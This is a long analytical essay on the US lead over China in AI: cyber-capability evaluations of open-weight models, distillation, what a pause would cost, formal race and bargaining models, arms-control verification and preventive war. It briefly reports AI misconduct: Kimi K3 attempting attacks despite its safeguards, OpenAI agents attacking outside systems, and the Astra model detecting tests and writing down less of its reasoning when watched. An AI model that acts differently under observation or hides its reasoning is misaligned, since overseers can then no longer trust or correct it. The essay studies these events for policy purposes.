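The gap in the network attack is wider than it looks from the number of steps completed, because the later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, according to TechInformed. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The difference in full exploits, however, is much too large to be chance.

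The tests leave out most of what makes real attacks difficult. The simulated network was built with a route for attackers to follow, nobody was defending it, and a model was not penalized for setting off an alarm. Each model also began with access to the network. The institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended systems on its own when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

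The American models ran without their system-level safeguards, as they did in CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2. Those safeguards are on for ordinary users, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Since Kimi K3's weights are public, a criminal group with enough chips can use it more freely than the stronger American models.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation explains why the model did worse here than on general tests. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, as the White House alleges, the training data would have contained few advanced attacks, because Anthropic blocks requests for them. This is speculation, but if it is right, safeguards against misuse also protect the American lead in the field where a few months matter most.

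UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The low figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. The high figure comes from a simulated network, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

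The estimate measures a past gap and predates the Kimi K3 test. It also does not show how soon an open-weight model would match the large jump in cyber ability that UK AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Based on the House committees' example of Z.ai's newest model, the lag would be about five months for building attack tools.

Cost matters too. One attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make roughly 70 attempts with the Chinese model for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts don't help if they all stall at the same step, and V4 Pro did worse on the network than an American model that was seven months older and not the best of its time.

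China did not need the best models to become a serious cyber threat. According to the Department of War, Chinese hackers in the Volt Typhoon campaign had gained access to critical American infrastructure and could disrupt the US military in a conflict. Hackers linked to the Chinese state were already using AI in 2024 to study networks and deceive people. Attackers who gained access years ago keep it until someone finds and removes them, regardless of which country has the better model.

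UK AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Those with access to the best closed models can search their own systems for flaws before attackers get models that are as good and have no effective safeguards. But defenders also have to install the repairs, and the slow adoption that Horowitz describes applies here too. A software company may fix a flaw within days. A hospital or power station may need months to test the repair and find a safe time to shut down the equipment, so a lead of four to seven months may already be too short for them.

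## Does a larger lead make AI development safer?

Developers, like defenders, could use a head start to improve safety before a rival catches up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in his widely read essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to take over AI research within a few years and thought the period around then would be the most dangerous. He argued that a country only a month or two ahead would have to rush through that period, while one with a lead of a year or two could give up part of it to work on aligning AI with its developers' intentions.

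The head of Anthropic now makes a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can study those problems directly. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so he wants the largest possible lead.

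The argument that a larger lead makes AI development safer depends on whether the leading country would slow down at all, and on how much of its lead it would lose by doing so.

### What a pause costs

Suppose the forward-looking gap is eight months, so the follower needs eight months to reach the leader's current level. If the leader stops for five months and the follower carries on as before, its lead is three months when it resumes. Running at half speed for ten months would use up about as much of the lead, if both sides normally improve at the same rate. Slowing down instead of stopping therefore spreads the delay over a longer period, but the leader still loses first place if the delay totals more than eight months.

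How much of a lead a pause uses up depends on how fast the follower will close the gap, so the forward-looking gap is the right measure. Counted from Kimi K3's release in July 2026, scaling01's forward-looking gap was nearly eight months, so a five-month American pause starting then would have left the United States a lead of a little under three months. The backward-looking gap for K3 was about five months on the ECI, which would suggest that the pause used up the whole lead, but that gap reflects how fast the leader had advanced from K3's level to its own.

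A government could not have relied on those three months, because if Moonshot had followed its own, steeper trend line, it would have matched Mythos Preview about a week after the pause ended.

Theft can eliminate the lead. If spies copied the leader's model weights two months into the five-month pause, the follower would catch up immediately. If it could then keep improving the stolen model at its usual speed, it would be three months ahead when the leader resumed. For this reason, Aschenbrenner wanted American labs to guard their secrets much more closely.

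Distillation also shortens the lead, but it can reduce how much of the lead is lost during a pause. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist "drafting", or riding close behind another to save energy. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a research group in Washington, that America's sixteenfold advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese developers recover about half of that. A follower that depends this much on the leader will slow down when the leader does. If it moved at half speed during the five-month pause, the lead would shrink by two and a half months instead of five.

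ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without an agreement and probably keep its lead. *America First* makes a similar argument but acknowledges that its evidence for China's dependence is mostly "a few interesting tweets."

The half-speed assumption may be generous if the leader's best model is already public. A follower eight months behind can keep distilling that model until it catches up, so a five-month pause in developing the next one would hardly slow it. The follower would slow down sooner if the leader held its best model back. ChinaTalk makes this argument when it finds that delaying releases would reduce the lead less than limiting compute would.

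Limits on compute may also shorten a lead less than one might expect. If a sixteenfold compute advantage gives American labs a 13-month lead, and each halving of their compute shortens it by the same amount, giving up half their compute would reduce the lead by a little over three months.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its safeguards against distillation have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards held, Chinese models might fall about 13 months behind, but they would then be improving independently, so each month of an American pause would shorten the lead by a full month. Even so, on these numbers, the United States would be eight months ahead after a five-month pause, compared with five and a half months if distillation continued.

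### Formal models of AI races

Economists and political scientists have used simplified mathematical models to study whether a lead changes how carefully developers behave. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a skill level c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

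A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's skill, and the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. The equilibrium, at which neither team can gain by changing only its own choice, follows in four steps:

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ.
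2. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the chance its AI would be safe.
3. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.
4. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if its lead is at least e.

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − Δ/e until the lead is as large as the enmity, and zero after that. With enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 gives a 75% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.4 gives 50%. This is the breathing-room argument in its simplest form. It implies that a lead is large enough once it equals the enmity, though nobody can measure enmity and AI capability on the same scale.

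More teams make the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer in skill. If each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum, the best of n teams has an expected lead over the second best of the maximum divided by n + 1. Going from two teams to five halves that lead.

Information also increases the danger, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. For example, suppose two teams have e = 1 and skill levels between 0 and 0.6. If neither knows anyone's skill, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If they know both skill levels, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, which averages 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

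That result depends on the assumption that even a tiny lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) lets races differ in how decisive they are. A state that performs 10% better might win 52% of the time in one race and 99% in another. The paper finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is less dangerous than each state knowing only its own, except when the race is very decisive. In this model, a large lead helps partly because both sides know about it. An American government that was eight months ahead but believed China had caught up might take as many risks as it would in a level race.

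As a lead grows, the leader may become more careful while the laggard becomes less so. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study such races in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper. A simple calculation shows why the laggard might gamble. Suppose it values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, and has a 10% chance of winning if it is careful. Cutting corners raises that chance to 30%, but a fifth of those victories would end in disaster. If the laggard thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, being careful is worth 0.10 and cutting corners is worth 0.24, so it gambles. If it values a rival's safe victory at 0.8, being careful is worth 0.82 and cutting corners 0.80, so it stays careful. A very large lead removes the temptation because the laggard couldn't catch up even by cutting corners.

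There is some experimental evidence for this behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it added to a risk capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The results suggest that people behaved unsafely partly because they feared falling behind and reacted to their opponent's choices, not just because they liked risk. However, each player in the game bore only their own risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm both sides, and governments may behave differently from individuals in a game.

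Even an unlimited lead would not remove the danger. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms advancing a technology that becomes more profitable and more dangerous, until each decides to stop for good. A firm with no rival continues as long as the next step raises its profits by a larger percentage than the risk of disaster it adds. For example, the firm goes ahead if another month of development would raise all future profits by 2% and carry a 1% risk of ruin.

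Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress either strengthens a firm's incentive to continue or leaves it unchanged. If it strengthens the incentive, a leader whose rival is further behind will stop earlier, but never earlier than a monopolist would. If it leaves the incentive unchanged, the size of the lead doesn't affect when the leader stops.

### How far ahead is enough?

The models show that a larger lead can make a leader more careful, but they don't establish how many months' lead is enough in practice. When Qian asked people in Washington, none of them seemed to have a clear answer. She infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", and worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

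By Amodei's figures, the present lead seems too short. He wants an extra year or two, but a forward-looking gap of eight months allows at most eight months of delay. To gain the remaining time, the United States would have to widen the lead, rely on China slowing down too, or reach an agreement. The last step of his plan is for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

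The time needed also depends on the task. Eight months may be plenty to repair a security system or test a finished model, but nobody knows how long it would take to solve the harder problems of alignment.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country should lead in, by how much and for how long. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that the country with the most powerful AI will still control it.

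An alternative is to decide in advance what would trigger a slowdown. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading existing AI. They also want to extend the American lead to buy time, but are not certain that the benefits of pacing AI development outweigh the drawbacks.

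Without such a commitment, a government may use its lead to go faster. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down because he wants to preserve the lead over China, and that he has said "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who thinks this way treats a larger lead as the goal, not as extra time to work on safety.

### Two ways to widen the gap

A country can widen its lead by slowing its rival or by speeding up, but speeding up is much less useful for safety. Suppose the leader will reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months and the follower in 32. If export controls delay the follower by four months, the leader has four more months to make its systems safe.

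If instead the leader speeds up by a quarter, it reaches the dangerous level in about 19 months, and its lead at that point grows from eight months to 13. The follower still arrives in month 32, so the leader has no more time overall. Five more of those 32 months come after it reaches the dangerous level instead of before. If the follower learns from the leader and also speeds up, arriving in month 28, everyone has four months less.

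It may be better to have more of the research time later, when AI systems are nearly dangerous. Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies that researchers learn more from a month spent studying such a system than from a month spent on a weak one. However, the leader would have to stop or slow down once it had built a nearly dangerous system. If it continued at full speed, the earlier acceleration would have brought the danger closer without any benefit.

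Speeding up may also provoke the rival. Supporters of racing usually treat AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes the rival more likely to race too, and that the advantages of racing may be smaller than they appear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would probably leave less time for alignment, divert money and people from safety research, and encourage secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

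Amodei acknowledges part of this problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a leading company has more power to pull others towards good safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He now proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. These measures would be a way to keep the lead without letting AI systems widen it as fast as they can.

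### Rivals in the same country

Even if the United States has an eight-month lead over China, an individual American company may have much less time to spare. If Anthropic were a month ahead of OpenAI and paused for five months, OpenAI would overtake it long before a Chinese company did. American development as a whole would continue, so the country would gain little time for safety. The danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model likewise depends on the gap between the two leading teams, whichever countries they are in.

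In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) calls the race among American companies for customers and investors a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. He also points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit the leader. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself.

Amodei's plan tries to address domestic competition before competition with China. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, although he says some of this would be legally difficult and need government support. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government in July to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination.

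### Pauses in practice

Some companies have made their safety promises depend on what their rivals do. In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (80,000 Hours, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, 2026).

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

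The new policy follows the logic of the breathing-room argument, since a company that pauses without a lead mostly lets a competitor take its place. It also freed Anthropic from an expensive promise at a time of intense competition. The policy's text cannot show which reason mattered more, or whether Anthropic would pause if it had a significant lead.

The pauses later that year give some evidence of what companies do. After its agents attacked outside systems, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks and stopped external cyber evaluations. In September, after another incident, OpenAI paused training and other work in which its most capable models use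 tools, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses show that a company can stop some of its most valuable work quickly, without a law or a treaty. They are poor evidence that a lead caused the companies to pause. Both were responding to failures of their own systems, which gave them reasons to stop whether or not they were ahead. Both also had close domestic rivals, so the race models, read strictly, predict that they would have kept going. Pausing may have been easier because they slowed down at about the same time, which left neither with long to gain ground on the other.

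The pauses also do not show how much a longer slowdown would reduce a lead. OpenAI began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after it allowed its largest run to go ahead, so a pause of a few weeks did not keep it from the frontier. But estimates of the gap with China are uncertain by months, so the effect of a two-week pause would be too small to detect.

Astra also shows that extra time does not guarantee an answer about whether a model is safe. According to 80,000 Hours, the researchers who tested Astra found that about half the time it could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The researchers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

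A stronger test would be a case in which a company with a clear lead held back a profitable model for many months to work on alignment. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The closest case is the company's restricted release of Mythos Preview, although Anthropic could still use that model to build the next one.

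## Does being ahead make a state more willing to accept limits?

A country that refuses to slow down alone might agree to do so if its rival does too. Amodei's plan ends with such an agreement, and analysts disagree about whether a larger American lead would make one easier to reach. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026) that it would, because Beijing will not accept real limits as long as it believes it can catch up. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) sees an opportunity in a narrower gap, because it would then be too risky for either country to let the other turn its best models into weapons without some shared understanding of red lines.

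### A bargaining model

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from a similar puzzle. War is costly, so two rational states should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In Fearon's example, two people can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. The $20 cost lowers the expected value of fighting from $50 to $30 for each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

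The same reasoning works for an AI race. In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, winning the race is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. The leader wins with probability p. Racing also carries a probability r of a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing. Instead of racing, the two sides can accept limits that remove this risk and divide the prize between them, for example through different caps on compute or access to chips and markets.

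1. Racing is worth p(1 − r) to the leader, so the leader accepts any share above that.
2. Racing is worth (1 − p)(1 − r) to the follower, so the follower accepts a deal if the leader's share is below 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r).
3. Subtracting the lower limit from the upper one leaves r.

The range of deals both sides would accept is therefore exactly as wide as the risk of disaster, however far ahead the leader is, but a lead shifts that range in the leader's favor. If p is 0.8 and r is 0.2, both sides would accept any deal that gives the leader a share between 0.64 and 0.84. The leader would rather race than accept an equal split. If the two sides are evenly matched and r is still 0.2, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so both would accept an equal split.

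A lead can also make racing itself safer, which leaves less to gain from an agreement. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader that is further ahead can be more careful. If a growing lead raises p to 0.9 and cuts r to 0.1, the range runs from 0.81 to 0.91, half as wide as before.

In the model, a disaster is no worse than losing the race, which is probably wrong if the disaster is AI that nobody can control. Suppose instead that both sides value winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −1. With p at 0.8 and r at 0.2, the leader would accept a share as low as 0.44, and the follower would accept any share. Both would then accept an equal split, despite the lead.

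### When both sides expect to win

All of this assumes that the two sides agree on the odds of winning. Suppose the leader gives itself an 80% chance and the follower gives itself 50%. If racing carries a 20% risk of disaster, the leader wants at least 0.64 of the prize (0.8 × 0.8) and the follower at least 0.40 (0.5 × 0.8). These demands add up to 1.04, more than there is to divide, so they race. If the risk is 30%, the demands add up to 0.91 and a deal is possible again.

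The higher risk makes a deal possible only if both sides believe in it. If the leader puts it at 30% and the follower at 5%, their demands add up to slightly more than 1 and no deal is possible. Something like this may have happened in 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland to discuss AI. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

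Scholars of war call it mutual optimism when both sides are hopeful about their chances. Fearon describes a case from 1904, when Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Russia therefore saw no reason to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, and Japan went to war. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more than Russia did about how good the Japanese army had become.

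Rational states could in principle resolve such a disagreement by telling each other what they know. Fearon argues that they often have good reasons not to. A state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, or hide it so that its rival cannot prepare. The rival knows this and discounts whatever it hears.

Public statements about AI fit the pattern. In a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the Chinese are "trailing substantially". According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators say Washington asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Both sides can support their claims with credible estimates, since the same analysis of Kimi K3 put the gap at six weeks by one measure and 11 months by another.

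Leaders may believe something different in private. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that the Mythos model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair" and that some thought they might never catch up. If China's leaders listen to these technologists, they could put their own chances well below 50%. But the newspaper also notes that Beijing could claim to be behind in order to win concessions, which it describes as a familiar pattern in US-China diplomacy.

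The two governments may also want different things. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says the Chinese see several races, and care most about spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of the economy. If so, both governments could expect to win without contradicting each other. A deal would also be easier to reach, because a limit on the most powerful models would hold China back less than the United States. Remler doubts that Chinese labs care so little about the frontier.

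### What inspectors would learn

Even a deal that suits both sides needs a way to check that each is keeping it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the fear of secret cheating does not by itself explain why such deals are rare, because a state can always let inspectors in. With perfect monitoring, each side would discover cheating at once and both would save the cost of an arms race, but inspectors also learn things other than whether a state is cheating.

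Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather use the information than keep the deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 10 by cheating successfully and loses 30 if caught. Cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of detection is at least 25%. If the most access the state can safely give inspectors would produce only a 15% chance of detection, no deal is possible. The exception is a weapon that the other side can watch without help, for instance by satellite.

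Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons. If China or the United States refused to open an AI lab to inspectors, the refusal would be similarly hard to interpret.

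Some technologies are harder to limit by agreement than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so states have accepted intrusive inspections of it. Drones and cyber weapons fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where military and civilian versions look alike and inspections could expose many unrelated secrets. States have hardly ever agreed to limit these technologies.

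AI probably belongs in the dead zone too. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, notes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the same model can advance scientific research and help to produce lethal effects. One way around this is to limit all very large training runs, so that inspectors do not need to know what a model is for. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1930s could similarly have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to distinguish military ones, but this would have hugely harmed their economies. A cap on only the few largest training runs would do much less economic harm, though the companies planning those runs would lose a great deal.

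A lead gives each side different things to hide. The leader mainly fears that inspectors will learn how to catch up. A copy of its model weights could erase its lead, and an inspector could remember a good training method without copying anything. The follower fears showing how weak it is. In 1933 the minister in charge of the British navy worried that inspections would expose the "bareness of the cupboard" and make France doubt Britain's promise to defend it. A Chinese lab might also have to reveal its smuggled chips, its rented data centres and its use of answers from American models. Washington could then cut these off, so the inspections would widen the gap.

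A larger lead also makes verification easier in the follower's country and harder in the leader's. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring has to be closer when cheating would bring an advantage sooner or matter more. A follower two years behind could cheat for a long time before it became dangerous, so the leader could accept fairly loose checks. A leader that cheated might soon have a decisive advantage, so the follower would want close checks on the labs whose secrets the leader most wants to protect.

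Coe and Vaynman think a trusted third party, better sensors and more open societies can ease the problem. For example, a US-Soviet missile treaty used a sensor at a factory gate that could detect banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. A device that measured how much computation a data centre performs, but not what it computes, might do the same for AI, though both governments would have to trust it.

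### Negotiating from strength

McGuire argues that the United States should widen its lead before negotiating limits, because China's willingness to accept them depends on whether it thinks it can catch up. He estimates that China is eight months behind and says Beijing believes it can close that gap. In his view, Beijing therefore treats safety talks as a way to obtain American technology and would refuse any limit that kept it from catching up. He argues that the gap could grow to 18 or 24 months if the United States closed the loopholes in its export controls. If China saw a wide and growing gap and regarded American AI as a grave threat, he expects it would welcome even modest limits on American AI. It would also be more likely to comply, because it would expect the United States to detect cheating with its superior models.

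In the bargaining model, this strategy works by making the follower less optimistic. It can fail if the leader's confidence rises more than the follower's falls. The table shows invented cases, each with a 20% risk of disaster. A deal is possible when the two sides' minimum demands add up to less than 1.

| | Leader's estimate of its own chance | Follower's estimate of its own chance | Sum of minimum demands | Deal possible? |
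|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower thinks it can catch up | 80% | 50% | 1.04 | No |
| Lead grows and the follower accepts this | 90% | 20% | 0.88 | Yes |
| Lead grows but the follower remains hopeful | 95% | 35% | 1.04 | No |
| Even race, both realistic | 50% | 50% | 0.80 | Yes |
| Even race, both optimistic | 65% | 65% | 1.04 | No |

The lead may not grow as much as McGuire hopes. The Institute for Progress's estimate suggests that each doubling of the compute advantage adds a little over three months to the lead. McGuire says China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms. That fiftyfold advantage would give a lead of about 18 months, which matches his lower figure. A 24-month lead would require roughly a 170-fold advantage. Even the lower figure assumes that China has only the chips it makes itself, but it already has many foreign chips that would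 take years to become obsolete.

McGuire explains more clearly why China would sign than why the United States would. He believes that both countries face risks such as terrorists using a model to make a biological weapon, and that reducing these risks will eventually require cooperation. But an American government two years ahead might think it could manage the risks alone, or prefer to use its lead to win.

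McGuire's main historical example supports a different explanation, that fear can do more than a lead to bring about an agreement. He points out that nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow produced nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that the first two agreements followed within nine months. The crisis, he says, gave both sides a visceral sense of responsibility for preventing a catastrophe. In the model, that is a rise in the risk both sides perceive, not a change in who is ahead. McGuire does not want to wait for an equivalent crisis in AI, because it might be terrible.

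### Why a follower may see a trap

States can want arms control for selfish reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) identifies three aims of arms control negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage. Governments have usually pursued several at once. An American proposal could therefore be a sincere attempt to make AI safer and still be designed to keep the United States ahead.

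Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap". According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire cites this as a reason to expect little good faith from Beijing, but a state that was behind and meant to keep its promises could reason the same way.

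A rule that sounds neutral, such as "nobody may grow", can be worse for the follower than having no rule. The United States has 72% of the world's AI compute and China has 10%, so capping both at present levels would give the United States about 88% of their combined total. A follower with a one-in-five chance of winning would rather race if the leader's share of the prize were 84%. The 88% is above that threshold if a share of compute is treated as a share of the prize, though this is a crude comparison.

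The leader could offer something in return. Fearon notes that states can make most disputes divisible with payments or by linking them to other issues. China most obviously wants chips. When Fudan University's AI governance centre wrote about the May 2026 summit in Beijing, it discussed chip export controls first. It said the meeting's value lay in a shared understanding of "bottom lines" and continued dialogue rather than in immediate breakthroughs, so these Chinese scholars seem open to limits of some kind.

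McGuire would keep export controls out of the talks. This removes the concession most useful for getting China to agree, but his concern is serious, because chips would help China catch up and the United States could not take them back if China later broke its word. A concession that did not affect the race would be safer, such as access to American AI services for medicine and science. China would then depend on its rival to keep providing those services.

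On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in 2025, Nathan Labenz described an earlier proposal by Dario Amodei that democracies use export controls to stay ahead and then persuade their rivals to give up competing in exchange for the benefits of AI. Labenz thought this sounded like regime change. His guest, Sullivan, replied that the United States should deal with China's government as it is.

Sullivan wants to keep the lead for its military, intelligence and economic uses, and to negotiate at the same time, without making talks wait for a wider lead. He recalls in his essay that Washington and Beijing needed more than a year to agree on a single sentence saying that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At that pace, waiting for an 18-month lead before starting serious talks could mean having no agreement when one becomes urgent. McGuire does not oppose talks, but he expects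 them to achieve little until the lead has grown.

### Agreement between near equals

The main advantage of parity is that both sides can accept simple rules. If racing carries a 20% risk of disaster, an equal split suits both sides as long as neither has more than a 62.5% chance of winning. The same cap on compute for both sides is easy to explain at home, and neither government has to sign an agreement that puts it second. In most of the formal models, a close race is also more dangerous, so both sides gain more by ending it.

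Near equals can also disagree more easily about who is ahead. In an even race, the deal is ruled out if each side puts its own chance of winning at just 65%. If estimates of the gap are uncertain by several months, honest analysts in both countries could report that their own side was winning. A follower clearly two years behind would have to ignore much more evidence to be as hopeful.

The American government has mostly believed it is ahead, and that belief has not made it eager to accept limits. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said the country cannot lose the "AI arms race". In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race.

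Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose limits regardless of which state is ahead, and emphasise how much AI could amplify a state's power. In the bargaining model, a more valuable prize does not rule out a deal, because both sides' demands grow in proportion to it. But it does make a disaster look less bad by comparison. It also makes cheating more rewarding, so inspections would have to be closer. For AI, the need for closer inspections may be the stronger objection to limits.

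### The talks after Mythos

The closest thing to a real test came in the spring of 2026, when Mythos Preview extended the American lead and showed how good models had become at breaking into computer systems. Within weeks, American officials were discussing an emergency channel for AI with China. The Los Angeles Times attributes the discussions to alarm in both Washington and Beijing.

Both Beijing and the Trump administration became more willing to talk about AI. Sullivan had urged the administration to continue the AI dialogue when it took office, but he found it uninterested until Mythos appeared. McGuire could reasonably attribute Beijing's change to a bigger American lead, but that lead hardly explains why Washington changed its mind too. Greater fear of the technology explains both changes. Domestic politics may also have contributed. Vaynman's 2026 book, as summarised by New Books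 Network, argues that political uncertainty within states, such as a change of leaders, can open the way to arms control.

In September the two governments agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for reporting incidents, neither of which limits what they can build. According to VOA, McGuire said afterwards that this may be close to the most the relationship can support, since China is still near enough to believe it can catch up. The agreement is weak evidence for any of these theories, because neither side had to give up anything in the AI race to reach it.

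## Could a growing lead provoke an attack?

McGuire expects China to accept limits once it sees that it cannot catch up. China might instead take preventive action to stop the United States from pulling further ahead. Preventive action means attacking or sabotaging a rival to keep it from becoming stronger, whereas pre-emption means striking first because an enemy seems about to attack. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who judged that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

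### The commitment problem

In the bargaining model, two states that agree about their chances of winning can always find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon explains that they may still fight if one is about to become much stronger. That state can promise to stick to today's terms, but it will later be able to demand better ones, and no court can enforce the promise. Its rival knows this and may fight while its own chances are still good. Scholars call this a commitment problem.

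The problem can arise even if both sides are well informed and neither wants to conquer the other. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, not an invasion. German leaders in 1914 thought that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger the stability of their ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making.

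Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift in power has to be to provoke an attack. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 every year. A war destroys a fraction d of it and gives the rest to the winner for good. The rising state would win a war with probability p today and p + Δ later, and both states care almost as much about the future as about the present.

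1. Fighting now is worth (1 − p)(1 − d) a year to the declining state.
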